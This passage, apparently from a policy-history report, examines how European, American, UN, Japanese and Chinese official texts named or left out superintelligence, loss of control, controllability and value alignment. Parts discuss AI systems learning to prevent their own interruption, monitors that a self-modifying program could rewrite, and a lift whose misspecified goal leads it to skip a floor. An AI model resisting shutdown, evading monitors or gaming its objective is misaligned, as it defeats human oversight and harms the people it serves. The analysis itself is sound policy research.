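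OPECST adopted the report unanimously on 14 March 2017. The report was advisory, but it had some standing. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy, was asked that September to define a national AI strategy and presented his own report in March 2018. He later praised the quality of the OPECST report at a hearing, as OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* records.

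De Ganay and Gillot wrote that superintelligence was not a risk in the short or medium term, that its imminence "relève du fantasme" (belongs to fantasy), and that the long-term threat was not certain. But they did not claim that superintelligence was impossible. In one heading they even allowed that the singularity may eventually "constituer un risque" (constitute a risk), though in the next they called it "un prophétisme dystopique indémontrable scientifiquement" (a dystopian prophecy that science cannot demonstrate).

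Under that second heading they wrote that "nier la possibilité d’une IA forte n’a pas de sens" (it makes no sense to deny that strong AI is possible). They thought it equally unreasonable to say whether it was imminent, since nobody could demonstrate this scientifically. Yet they had themselves called its imminence a fantasy. They could reply that existing systems were so limited that they could confidently rule out strong AI arriving soon, even if they could not confidently give a date. But that would be a forecast based on the state of the art, and it would need the same evidence as any other forecast.

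Vinge used "the singularity" to mean the creation of something cleverer than people, after which nobody could predict events. De Ganay and Gillot instead defined it as the transition from weak AI to strong AI. Under their definition, anyone who thinks machines might one day match people is talking about the singularity, so that modest claim takes on the reputation of Vinge's more extravagant one.

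That reputation owed a lot to Kurzweil, whom the rapporteurs called the main propagator of "ce risque existentiel" (this existential risk). The description is odd because Kurzweil was an enthusiast, who expected humans to become immortal and the singularity to follow three years later. The rapporteurs also called him the chief prophet of transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology, which they compared to a religion. They had met Bostrom and his colleague Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. Their discussion of the singularity quotes Armstrong's warning that strong AI might come sooner than expected, but it does not examine why he and Bostrom worried about strong AI.

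The dismissal supported the rapporteurs' first proposal, which was to avoid overly strong legal constraints on AI research. They rejected a broad use of the precautionary principle with the words "la peur ne doit pas paralyser" (fear must not paralyse). Their fifteenth and last proposal called for vigilance about "spectacular and alarmist" uses of the concept of AI. One reason for this was safety, because they feared that people would mistake real problems for science fiction and ignore them.

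Several years later, in OPECST's follow-up report on generative AI, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin went back over the history of AI and its strong presence in science fiction. They also analysed about ten projects for governing AI worldwide and made 18 recommendations, five of them for the international summit in Paris in February 2025.

### Silence in a British reply

Two UK parliamentary committees examined AI in these years, the Commons science committee in 2016 and a Lords committee in 2018. The Lords followed up their inquiry in 2020. The government's reply of February 2021, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, does not mention general AI, superintelligence or the singularity, even to exclude them.

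The document covers data, ethics, jobs, regulation, the machinery of government, autonomous weapons and visas. The definitions in its passage on weapons come closest to the question of control. NATO's definition, which the UK had accepted, describes an autonomous system as one that follows "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action" towards its goals. Ministers used it to compare official terms and drew no conclusions about more capable machines. The only research they cited from Bostrom's institute at Oxford was a survey of where AI researchers would like to work, in which 58 per cent chose the United States and 35 per cent the UK.

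The ministers' silence on general AI is weaker evidence than Germany's explicit choice, because they were answering the Lords' recommendations one by one and none of those concerned general AI. The closest was a request for a strategy that would help society to benefit from AI and not be "taken advantage of by it". Seven months after the ministers replied, the same government published a national strategy that discussed non-aligned AGI.

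### The case for leaving them out

A government has good reasons to exclude both terms. Ministries act through laws, budgets and staff, all of which depend on facts that officials can check, and nobody can check whether a machine is conscious. De Ganay and Gillot quote David Sadek, research director at the Institut Mines-Télécom, who made this point by saying that we can no more picture the workings of an unknown machine than those of another human being. Inspectors could not enforce a law against building conscious machines without a test for consciousness, and philosophers may never agree on one.

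The singularity is an even worse subject for policy. The rapporteurs list Kurzweil's timetable, in which computers match the processing capacity of the brain in 2020, laws govern relations between humans and robots in 2022, people become immortal in 2042 and the singularity arrives in 2045. A forecaster who misses one of these dates can move it, and nothing observed before 2045 would refute the last one. The rapporteurs also point to earlier failed predictions, quoting the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who observed that people had been promising intelligent computers for half a century.

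The White House's argument involved comparing how well each policy would turn out if the fears were justified. If the singularity is by definition a point after which nobody can predict events, a government cannot estimate this for any policy. It therefore has no basis for preferring one way of preparing to another, so it may as well choose whichever policy is best if no singularity comes.

A strategy also has to focus on something. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes that all AI built so far counts as weak AI. Ministers dividing up €3 billion over seven years could reasonably spend it on technology that existed. On this view, they were leaving strong AI to universities until there was something to govern, without denying that it might come.

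The case for excluding these ideas from policy is convincing about consciousness and Kurzweil's dates, but less convincing about capability. All existing AI will be weak until somebody builds the first strong system, so its weakness today does not show how far away strong AI is. Officials may be unable to foresee what a superhuman machine would do, but before one is built they can find out whether engineers know how to switch off existing machines. They can also measure computing power, the range of tasks one system can perform and the quality of its results, whether or not they believe in a singularity.

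### Minds and capabilities

"Strong AI" is a poor name for what policy should leave out, because it covers both whether a machine understands or experiences anything and whether it can do what people can do. Whether people could stop the machine depends mostly on its capabilities, since a machine with no inner life could still outplan its operators. An official who sets aside the question about minds can therefore set aside the question about capability without noticing.

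The French report uses an argument about minds to dismiss a claim about capability. De Ganay and Gillot first discuss a superintelligence that would exceed the whole range of human abilities. After about a page on whether anyone can predict its arrival, they conclude that such ideas are fantasies, "notamment" (in particular) fantasies about algorithms becoming conscious. They then express sympathy for Searle and describe the Chinese room as an attempt to show that AI can only ever be weak AI. A page later, they say that such observations lead them to dispute "le fantasme de l'intelligence artificielle forte" (the fantasy of strong AI). But Searle's argument concerned whether a machine could have a mind, and it assumed that the man in the room answers perfectly, so it does not rule out machines that outperform humans.

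The rapporteurs' best defence is that capability may depend on having something like a mind. Raja Chatila, a roboticist whom they cite several times, thought that a machine would need to perceive itself before it could be as intelligent as a human, and that existing robots failed outside narrow settings because they did not understand their own actions. If he was right, doubting that machines could have minds was also a reason to doubt how capable they could become. The rapporteurs could point to AlphaGo, which had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 but could not talk or tell a cat from a dog, which any human beginner at Go can do.

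But engineers can observe what a system does, without deciding whether it is conscious, to test for the faculties on Chatila's list, such as interpreting an environment, taking initiative and evaluating oneself. AlphaGo's limits were specific to that program. By 2026, developers had built ordinary chatbots that could hold a conversation and identify the animals in a photograph, without first settling the question of consciousness.

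The rapporteurs themselves provide the clearest evidence for separating the question of loss of control from that of strong AI. A few pages before they discuss the singularity, in a passage on safety and robustness, they treat "la perte de contrôle" (loss of control) as a real problem that needs research. They describe a study by Thierry Berthier, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia and Olivier Kempf of how AI systems might set off a military crisis. The three researchers assumed that the AI had no wish to do harm, no understanding of its own activity, and only abilities that already existed or were under development. The danger came from a chain of human choices and automatic processes, each of which might be harmless alone. Ganascia was also one of the experts the rapporteurs cited against an early superintelligence, so he evidently saw no conflict between doubting strong AI and studying loss of control.

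In the same passage, the rapporteurs write that people must always be able to stop a robot, and that the question may arise for AI more generally. They mention Google's work on a "red button" for systems that might learn to prevent their own interruption. These problems don't depend on machine consciousness, and a more capable system would make them harder. In their discussion of strong AI, the rapporteurs could therefore have set consciousness aside and still asked whether a person could stop a machine that plans better than they do.

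The White House had already defined general AI by its behaviour alone, which kept the questions separate. De Ganay and Gillot devoted several pages of their report to the White House's work on AI.

The German Federal Government's strategy defined strong AI by ability alone, which avoids confusing capability with having a mind. But this definition also rules out the best argument for excluding strong AI, that consciousness is not a ministry's business. It is harder to argue that machines that equal or exceed human intellectual capabilities are irrelevant to a document largely about jobs, industry and research. The exclusion therefore has to rest on strong AI being far off or unlikely, and the strategy's definition includes no forecast to support either claim.

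A Belgian policy paper, Paquot (2021), describes AGI more candidly than either government did. It equates AGI with strong AI and calls it "l'IA de la science-fiction", but adds that many teams around the world are working on it. A government that sees AGI only as science fiction will not think to check the progress of the well-funded laboratories that have declared it their aim.

Finland, Norway and several other countries were also preparing national AI strategies in these years. The definitions in these strategies matter for longer than the budgets, because later officials inherit them and are likely to use the same categories when they approach general AI. A strategy for weak AI gives those officials a list of fields to fund, but no instruction to check whether the systems in those fields are still weak.

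## "Superintelligence" and "loss of control" as names for a danger to humanity

German and French officials did not treat strong AI and the singularity as matters for policy. In May 2016, a draft before a committee of the European Parliament included a warning that machines more intelligent than people could threaten human survival. The committee removed the warning in January 2017, before the full Parliament voted.

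### The draft of May 2016

Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the centre-left S&D group, was the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur on robotics, responsible for drafting its report and steering it to a vote. According to *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee, a working group had been preparing the rules since 2015. The resulting text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), deals mainly with who should pay when a robot causes harm. At this stage, it did not bind the committee or the Parliament.

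The draft's opening recitals list worries about lost jobs, physical safety, data protection and human dignity. The list ends with recital I, which describes superintelligence and loss of control without using either term. Delvaux wrote that AI could "surpass human intellectual capacity" "within the space of a few decades". "If not prepared for", this could challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and, as a consequence, "perhaps also" its capacity to decide its own destiny and ensure "the survival of the species".

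Delvaux hedged throughout, writing that there was "ultimately" a "possibility", that AI "could" surpass people, that this "could pose a challenge" and that survival was "perhaps" at stake. But she made the claim directly, whereas the White House, five months later, presented extinction as somebody else's dystopian vision. Their forecasts overlapped, since the arrival of such machines in 30 years would fit both. Given that interval, the White House saw little reason to change current policy, while Delvaux wrote that the outcome depended on whether people prepared.

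She did not say what preparation would involve. In her draft, she asked the European Commission for research programmes with "short-term verification of the outcomes" and proposed to begin with civil liability. Most of her practical proposals, such as a register of advanced robots and a European agency to monitor them, would have made sense without recital I.

### Five amendments

In October 2016, members of the European Parliament tabled five amendments to the recital. One, from the liberals Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, would have deleted it, and the other four would have changed it in different ways.

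| Version | When AI could surpass people | Condition | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, May 2016 | "within the space of a few decades" | "if not prepared for" | Humanity's control of its creation, its destiny and "the survival of the species" |
| Amendment 61, Axel Voss | As in the draft | None | None |
| Amendment 62, Angel Dzhambazki | As in the draft | "if not closely monitored" | As in the draft, but "at some future point" |
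| Amendment 63, Notis Marias | As in the draft, but only "to some degree" | As in the draft | As in the draft |
| Amendment 64, Mady Delvaux | "in a long-term perspective" | As in the draft | As in the draft |
| Committee report and resolution, 2017 | "in the long-term" | None | None |

Delvaux's own amendment replaced "a few decades" with a "long-term perspective". Many people reading the original forecast in 2016 could expect to live long enough to check it, but the amended version set no date by which it could be checked. She gave no reason for the change. She may have dropped the date because she had come to doubt it, or to save the rest of the sentence.

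Dzhambazki, a Bulgarian in the conservative ECR group, kept the date but weakened the link between the machines and the danger. He replaced preparing with monitoring, which a government can do for years without acting, much as the White House proposed to watch for milestones. He also put the challenge to human control "at some future point", so the machines might arrive within decades and the challenge could come at any time afterwards. His version still mentioned the survival of the species.

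Marias, a Greek member of the same group, added only the words "to some degree". A machine only slightly better than people would not be a superintelligence, and it is harder to see why it would endanger the species. But Marias did not dismiss the danger, since he also proposed a new recital citing Stephen Hawking's objections to the technology.

Voss, a German Christian Democrat, did the reverse of Delvaux, keeping the reference to a few decades and cutting everything about control and survival. The English version of his amendment ends mid-sentence, with AI surpassing human intellectual capacity "in a manner".

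### What the Parliament adopted

The committee voted on 12 January 2017, and according to Genethique's *European Parliament* (2017), 17 of the 21 members present supported the amended text. The clause appears as recital Q in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), and mentions only "a possibility that in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". It in effect combines Delvaux's change of date with Voss's cut, which together reduced the recital from 63 words to 16.

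The committee had removed the condition, the loss of control and the threat to survival. This left a forecast of machines cleverer than people, which an AI enthusiast could accept as readily as a pessimist. A reader could not tell from the recital whether such machines were a reason to regulate, invest or do nothing.

The committee also removed the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, so some members may have been cutting speculation of every kind, not only fears. But the committee did more to reassure the industry than to restrain it. It added two warnings against stifling innovation and a statement that the rules "must not affect the process of research, innovation and development in robotics".

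The full Parliament passed the resolution on 16 February by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The shortened clause is recital P of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It moved up one letter because the plenary had struck out an earlier recital on job losses. Afterwards, in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), Delvaux regretted that a "right-wing coalition" had refused to consider possible harm to the labour market.

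No committee or chamber of the Parliament therefore adopted the sentence about the survival of the species, but it continued to circulate. On 24 January, 12 days after the committee had voted for the shorter version, the website Future Timeline (2017) still quoted the original sentence as part of the committee's report.

### Control "at all times"

The members did ask for human control in the resolution's operative text. In paragraph 3, they consider it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The corresponding paragraph of Delvaux's draft had dealt with research funding. Her request for "short-term verification" had also become a call for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". In these respects the final operative text went further than the draft, although the recital that would have explained it was gone.

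Without that explanation, paragraph 3 is hard to interpret. It also discusses the emotional attachment that children and elderly people may form to robots, which suggests that the members were thinking of machines in homes and hospitals. The paragraph conflicts with the resolution's definition of a robot's autonomy as the ability to act "independently of external control or influence". The two could be compatible if control means the power to step in and stop a machine, rather than to direct everything it does. That reading is sensible, but a machine more intelligent than its operators might be able to prevent them from stepping in, a possibility that Delvaux's original recital had raised.

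Paragraph 3 also does not specify who must guarantee control. In paragraph 7, by contrast, the members call on the Commission and the member states to support research, so those bodies are answerable for whether it happens. The annexed licence for robot designers recommends "kill switches", but the code of conduct it accompanies is voluntary.

The recital right after the shortened clause also mentions "human control". It began as an amendment by Max Andersson, a Swedish Green, and concerns automated decisions about people, such as those a public authority might make with an algorithm. In the adopted recitals, control therefore first appears as a safeguard for individuals, without any mention that humanity as a whole might lose it.

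### A briefing at the United Nations

Diplomats had heard a much more direct warning on 7 October 2015, when Bostrom and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke at UN Headquarters in New York. They spoke at a side event, a meeting held alongside the General Assembly where states make no formal decisions. Georgia's UN mission organised it with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The event was mainly about national plans for dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, because Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support.

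Gizmodo reported that Bostrom described superintelligence as an existential risk and the "control problem" as its most critical challenge. He told the meeting that the solutions people first think of fail on closer examination, and that engineers would need working controls before they built the machines. He recommended creating a field of research on the problem, attracting leading mathematicians and computer scientists to it, and having AI developers work closely with safety researchers. He also wanted all long-range AI projects to commit to the common good of humanity. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) quotes his view that "all the really big existential risks" come from human activity, not natural disasters.

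The host's own account, UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), does not use the word "superintelligence". It counts 130 participants from more than 65 countries and describes the briefing as a way to raise awareness of what AI and robots can do or probably will do. The danger it discusses is misuse, particularly by terrorists, who might use autonomous systems to deliver the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials that the meeting was about. UNICRI's director, Cindy Smith, spoke of a shared duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs".

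Loss of control is a different problem from misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm, as a terrorist might with a drone. Bostrom was worried about a machine that does what nobody wants. Keeping AI away from criminals would do little to prevent this, since even a careful and well-meaning laboratory could lose control of what it built. UNICRI is a crime institute, so it unsurprisingly gave most weight to misuse.

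UNICRI followed the meeting with a centre on AI and robotics. Its slides from November 2016 list the centre's aims as raising awareness of both risks and benefits and informing policymakers so that their policies would be "balanced" (UNICRI, 2016). Two invited speakers had warned of superintelligence, but this evidence does not show that the UN itself did.

### California's endorsement

The California Legislature used the word "superintelligence" in an official text, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), also known as ACR 215. It is a concurrent resolution, which states the view of both chambers but does not make law. The resolution reproduces in full a list of principles that AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers drew up at Asilomar, California, in January 2017.

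Five of the principles concern "longer-term issues". Under Principle 21, risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", must be planned for and mitigated in proportion to their expected impact. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. Under Principle 23, "Common Good", people should develop superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, not just one state or organisation. Bostrom had made a similar recommendation in New York.

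The principles use stronger language than anything the European Parliament adopted, but the legislature did little with them. All 23 are in the "whereas" clauses. After the word "Resolved", the legislature only expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy, and tells the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to its author. Principle 21 requires planning for existential risks, but the legislature didn't assign anyone to do it or set a deadline.

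Kevin Kiley, the Republican assemblyman who introduced the resolution, told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". He stressed that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed the principles and that Elon Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Senate passed the resolution unanimously, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). CalMatters' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 51 minutes of committee hearings and 11 minutes on the floor of the two chambers.

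This agreement is weak evidence that the legislators feared superintelligence, because supporting the resolution had no downside for them. That also explains why the word stayed in the text. The Californian legislators were endorsing a finished list, and they could not have removed one principle and still endorsed all 23. Members in Strasbourg were writing their own text and asking the Commission for a law, so they had a reason to argue over each clause.

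The California Assembly endorsed the principles again in 2023, five years after its first endorsement, but still did not say who should do the planning. Its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new resolution "virtually identical" to the old one and judged the principles as relevant as they had been in 2017. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023), the resolution passed the Assembly by 74 votes to none and went to the Senate's judiciary committee.

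### The case for naming the danger

The best argument for plain naming is that nobody can be held responsible for an unnamed danger. Liability law often works this way. In its robotics resolution, the European Parliament notes that existing rules cover harm from a robot when a manufacturer, operator, owner or user "could have foreseen and avoided" it. A company that builds a dangerous machine can more easily claim that it could not have foreseen the harm if no public body has described the danger, but if a legislature has described it, the company has to explain why it ignored the warning.

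Naming a danger also directs officials to work on it. In the European Parliament's plenary debate of 15 February 2017, recorded in *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), the research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, spoke at length about liability, product safety, data protection and employment, all of which the members had described in detail. He did not discuss how anyone would keep control of machines more capable than people, and the text before him, which left that danger out, gave him little reason to.

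Virginie Rozière, a French member of Delvaux's group, said in the same debate that it might be more comfortable to look away and imagine that difficult questions would disappear "d'elles-mêmes" (by themselves). She was defending the whole report, including its passages on jobs and privacy, but her point applies especially to extinction. A legislature can amend a bad product-safety law after the first accidents, but it would have no such chance after an extinction. Somebody therefore has to raise the danger while it is still hypothetical, which is when it is most likely to sound absurd.

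The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a 2025 bill, *AB 316* (2025), cites ACR 215 in support of barring defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The bill would stop people from shifting the blame to a machine, which is close to what advocates of naming the danger hope for. The committee draws from the principles an admonition to "recognize" that AI's risks are potentially catastrophic or existential, but that word is not in the resolution, which requires planning and mitigation. The committee's main example is an airline chatbot that misled a passenger about a discount for funeral travel, a harm far from catastrophic. The case for the bill would have been almost as strong without any mention of existential risk.

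Liability is a poor tool against extinction because it compensates people after the harm, and extinction would leave no one to compensate. The insurance schemes and compensation funds in the robotics resolution could deal with a defective care robot, but they would be useless if humanity permanently lost control of its machines. That danger calls for duties that apply beforehand, such as testing a system before its release or proving that its operators can shut it down. Naming a danger may be necessary for assigning responsibility, but it is not enough. Delvaux's draft named this one and proposed no such duties in response to it.

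### The case against

Opponents of naming the danger plainly can argue that doing so makes a legislature look foolish and so weakens the rest of what it says. Kallas told the plenary that people who think about robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* "get it wrong". Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, wanted legislators to keep their vision "closer to the ground" and thought it wrong to mix science fiction with the real need to settle questions such as liability. Arne Gericke, a German conservative, compared the report to "ein billiger Groschenroman" (a cheap dime novel).

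This is a serious practical objection. A directive on liability needed the support of the Commission and the member states, and one sentence about human extinction could have given a reluctant minister an excuse to dismiss the rest. Putting a date on a warning is also risky, because if a legislature predicts a danger within a few decades and it does not appear, the public may be slower to believe the next warning.

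But all three speeches came after the committee had removed the sentence about survival. Gericke mainly objected to a proposal to consider giving advanced robots the legal status of "electronic persons". After the vote, a commentator on JD Supra, a legal news site, alluded to the resolution's opening mention of Frankenstein by joking that it was unclear whether the 19th or the 21st century had inspired the legislators. Removing the sentence did not protect the report from ridicule. The members had kept the mention of Frankenstein but cut the only passage that gave even a tentative reason to take the fear behind it seriously.

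These documents show little sign of the problem raised by the other objection, that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. The objection is that attention is limited, and that people who lose their jobs to machines, or whom an algorithm treats unfairly, have a stronger immediate claim on it than people who might suffer from a hypothetical superintelligence. Delvaux's draft mentioned the threat to survival in one recital and devoted pages to driverless cars, medical robots and personal data. In the plenary debate, Laura Ferrara of Italy and Gilles Lebreton of France both said that AI might or would surpass human intelligence, then quickly moved on to present concerns such as privacy and legal responsibility. At the UN, the established subject of weapons materials shaped the official account of superintelligence, rather than the reverse.

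The objections are stronger against "extinction" than against "loss of control". Delvaux's recital described a sequence in which people first lose control of their creation, then of their destiny, and finally perhaps lose their lives. A government can act on the first step alone, because engineers can test whether operators can stop a particular system, and a legislator can ask for such a test without predicting human extinction. None of the five amendments would have kept the warning about control while dropping the one about survival, so the members who wanted to remove the most speculative part of the sentence also removed the most practical part in their amendments.

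## "Controllability" and "value alignment" as names for engineering problems

In 2016, while members of the European Parliament disputed how soon machines might surpass people, officials in Tokyo and Washington wrote about control without giving a date. They treated control as a property that engineers could design and test, and the Americans treated "value-alignment" the same way. A government that takes this position can start work at once, because a reliable off switch is useful whether general AI is ten years away or impossible.

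### The American research plan

The clearest example is *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the National Science and Technology Council released in October 2016 with the report that set aside fears of superintelligence. Later administrations updated the plan in 2019 and 2023. A task force of federal officials wrote it under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who ran the intelligence agencies' research arm. The plan could help direct the roughly $1.1 billion a year that the government spent on unclassified AI research, but it could not increase that amount.

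The fourth of its seven strategies is to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. Before any system came into widespread use, the task force wanted assurance that the system would operate "in a controlled manner". It listed five research topics, including explaining a system's results and resisting cyberattacks. The last topic, "long-term AI safety and value-alignment", has a heading and two sentences.

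The task force wrote that AI systems "may eventually become capable of 'recursive self-improvement'", meaning that the software, rather than a human programmer, makes substantial changes to itself. This is the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion, but the task force did not mention an explosion. Its definition also does not require that the changes improve the software.

The second sentence lists four kinds of research that would make such systems safe. One is a self-monitoring architecture, which checks whether a system's behaviour is still consistent with "the original goals of human designers". This could be a second program that assesses each action of the main one. Elsewhere in the plan, the task force discusses this two-tier design as a way to build ethical AI. The monitor is useful only if the main program cannot rewrite it too. It also relies on a written version of the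 designers' goals, so it will not detect mistakes they made in writing them down.

Confinement means keeping a system cut off from the outside world until people have finished evaluating it. It relies on a good evaluation, since otherwise nobody would know when it was safe to end the confinement.

In value learning, a system infers "the values, goals, or intentions of users" instead of receiving them as instructions. One version is the game Hadfield-Menell and Russell devised for a person and a robot. Bostrom's institute also recommended this research in its submission to the White House consultation, which MIRI excerpts, but cautioned that users may not be perfectly rational. A system that only observes a man watching videos until three in the morning cannot easily tell whether he loves the videos or wishes he had gone to bed. Boeing wrote in its submission that teaching an AGI to "like"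 humanity would require training data, which had already proved "very labor intensive" to produce.

Finally, the task force asked for "value frameworks that are provably resistant to self-modification". A system that rewrites its own code might change its goals by accident, or to make them easier to meet, and a proof could rule this out for every later version. But if the original values are wrong, people will want to correct them. The designers would therefore need a way to change the values that the system could not use itself, even after it had made itself more capable.

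The task force gave no forecast beyond "may eventually", and it did not explain what might happen if the research failed.

### A lift with the wrong goal

Earlier in the same chapter, the task force lists "goal misspecification" among the reasons AI systems are hard to make safe. It says that human goals are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goals "may not match the goals that were intended by the programmer".

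A lift can have this problem. Suppose that the owner of an office building wants people to reach their floors quickly, and that a programmer gives the lift's software the goal of making the average wait as short as possible. The software records a wait when a passenger boards. In one hour, 90 people call the lift from the lower floors and 10 call it from the top floor. If the lift answers every call, people on the lower floors wait 30 seconds on average and people on the top floor wait 60, so the overall average is

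(90 × 30 + 10 × 60) / 100 = 33 seconds.

If the lift never goes to the top floor, it returns to the lower floors sooner and the average wait there falls to 20 seconds. The ten people at the top never board, so the software records no wait for them, and the overall average is also 20 seconds. Software that learns from its results will therefore stop sending the lift to the top floor.

The task force distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its formal specifications, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. The lift does what its programmer wrote, so it would pass verification but fail validation.

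The example also shows why the same mistake can be harmless in one machine and serious in another. Let V(a) be the score that the programmer's goal gives to an action a, and U(a) the value of that action to the people concerned. The system chooses the available action with the highest V. Adding actions can never lower the highest available V, but it can lower the U of the action the system chooses. If the lift had no way to skip a floor, the flawed goal would do no damage. The harm depends on both the error in the goal and what the system can do, but the term "goal misspecification" describes only the error.

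### Japan's controllability principle

Japan proposed controllability as an international principle six months before the American plan. At a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, the minister for internal affairs and communications, suggested that the seven countries lead a discussion of guidelines for AI research and development. Her ministry's handout, *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, lists eight principles, the third of which is "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans".

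Takaichi proposed the guidelines as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", according to a ministry official's slides (Tsuchiya 2018, *Towards AI Network Society*), and the other ministers agreed. The phrase "AI network system" reflects her ministry's responsibility for telecommunications. The ministry was thinking mainly of AI systems that connect to one another.

A conference of advisory experts then worked out the details and published draft guidelines with nine principles in July 2017. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced them in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The controllability principle now read, "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems."

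The 2017 sentence is clearer than the 2016 handout about who has to act, but it requires less of them. A developer who thought carefully about controllability but did not ensure that people could control the system could meet the 2017 principle but not the 2016 one. The 2017 sentence also leaves out "by humans" and does not explain what makes a system controllable. *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, a study of the guidelines by the law professor Kozuka, describes the parallel sentence on security as tautological, and the same criticism applies to this one.

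The experts' comments on the principle are more useful. According to Kozuka, they encourage developers to "conduct verification and validation in advance" and to consider human supervision and countermeasures such as shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network. An inspector could check each of these without taking a position on superintelligence. Under the separate principle of transparency, developers should also make it possible to find out how a self-learning system came to cause harm, even if it learned the harmful behaviour after they finished coding it.

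The comments therefore contain the beginnings of a safety test, but nobody had to carry it out. Kozuka notes that the experts avoided the question of legal liability and did not discuss enforcement. He suggests that they may have meant the guidelines as a "safe harbour" that would let developers who complied at least show they had no bad motive. The OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, an entry in its policy database, puts the annual budget below one million and records no evaluation. The guidelines did last, however. In April 2024, two Japanese ministries, MIC and METI, merged them with two later sets into a single guide for businesses, which they summarised in *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

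The guidelines covered a very wide range of software. Preferred Networks, a machine-learning company in Tokyo, complained about this in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), an opinion for a government group that was drafting principles for a "human-centred AI society". The experts had defined AI software as software that can change its own outputs or programs during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. The company pointed out that ordinary programs do this too. For example, software for typing Japanese reorders its suggested characters based on the user's earlier choices. The definition could therefore cover both typing software and the American task force's self-improving system, which would also change its own program as it ran.

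### What "controllable" means in China

The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, has at least three meanings in official writing. It can mean that people can direct and stop a machine, that the state can direct a technology, or that China can obtain a technology without relying on foreigners.

A system can be controllable in one of these senses but not another. A Chinese-made system that ignored its operators would be controllable in terms of supply but not operation, while a foreign program that obeyed every command would be controllable only in terms of operation. A Chinese chatbot that helped its users discuss banned subjects would obey those users and not depend on foreign suppliers, but the state would not regard it as controllable.

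The concern with supply was well established before China had a national plan for AI. Rhodium Group's *Preventing Deglobalization* (2016) discusses a "Secure and Controllable" standard in China's rules for banking and insurance. Brookings (2021) reports that leaders at the industry ministry thought foreign networks tended not to be "controllable", so they concluded that China must build networks that were "independent and controllable". A foreign router would fail this test even if an engineer understood every part of it and could switch it off at any moment.

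According to MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, the 2017 AI development plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an initial system of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025, to "ensure the safe, reliable and controllable development of AI", and a comprehensive system by 2030. "Controllable" here describes the development of AI, which suggests a government steering an industry more than an operator stopping a machine. Carnegie Endowment (2024) interprets the leadership's habitual use of the phrase in a similar way, saying that for years the leaders seemed concerned with protecting the country and with "sovereign control over AI", not with whether the systems worked safely.

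The governance principles of June 2019 are closer to engineering. They came from an expert committee that the government had created that February, according to CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019). DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives the heading of the fifth principle as "Secure/safe and controllable", with both adjectives because the Chinese word *anquan* means safety as well as security. Under this heading, the committee asked that AI systems "continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" and become harder to tamper with, all of which are properties of a machine. The committee also wanted systems to become "supervisable", but did not specify whether an operator or a state agency would supervise them. A Chinese industry alliance used the engineering sense in a draft pledge that systems will operate controllably "throughout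 their lifecycle", in the wording of DigiChina's *Translation*.

The committee put its concern about the future in a different principle, "agile governance", which asked the parties involved in AI development to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". Like the American task force, the committee did not give a date or describe a disaster. It treated controllability as something to improve gradually, and did not say whether it would still be achievable in more advanced systems.

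China's ethical norms of September 2021 state most directly that people should control AI. One of their six basic principles is that AI must be "controllable and trustworthy", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines*. Under the norms, as summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, people have the right to refuse an AI service, to stop interacting with it and to suspend the system's operation "at any time", so that AI is "always under human control". The institute expected companies to find these requirements extremely burdensome. However, the translators note in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) that the norms have no enforcement method or penalties.

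Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told the South China Morning Post that the Chinese state was thinking seriously about long-term changes "from social alienation to existential risks". She may be right, but the controllability norm is weak protection against existential risks. A right to suspend a system obliges the company to provide a switch, but that right doesn't give the user control if the system itself prevents the switch from working.

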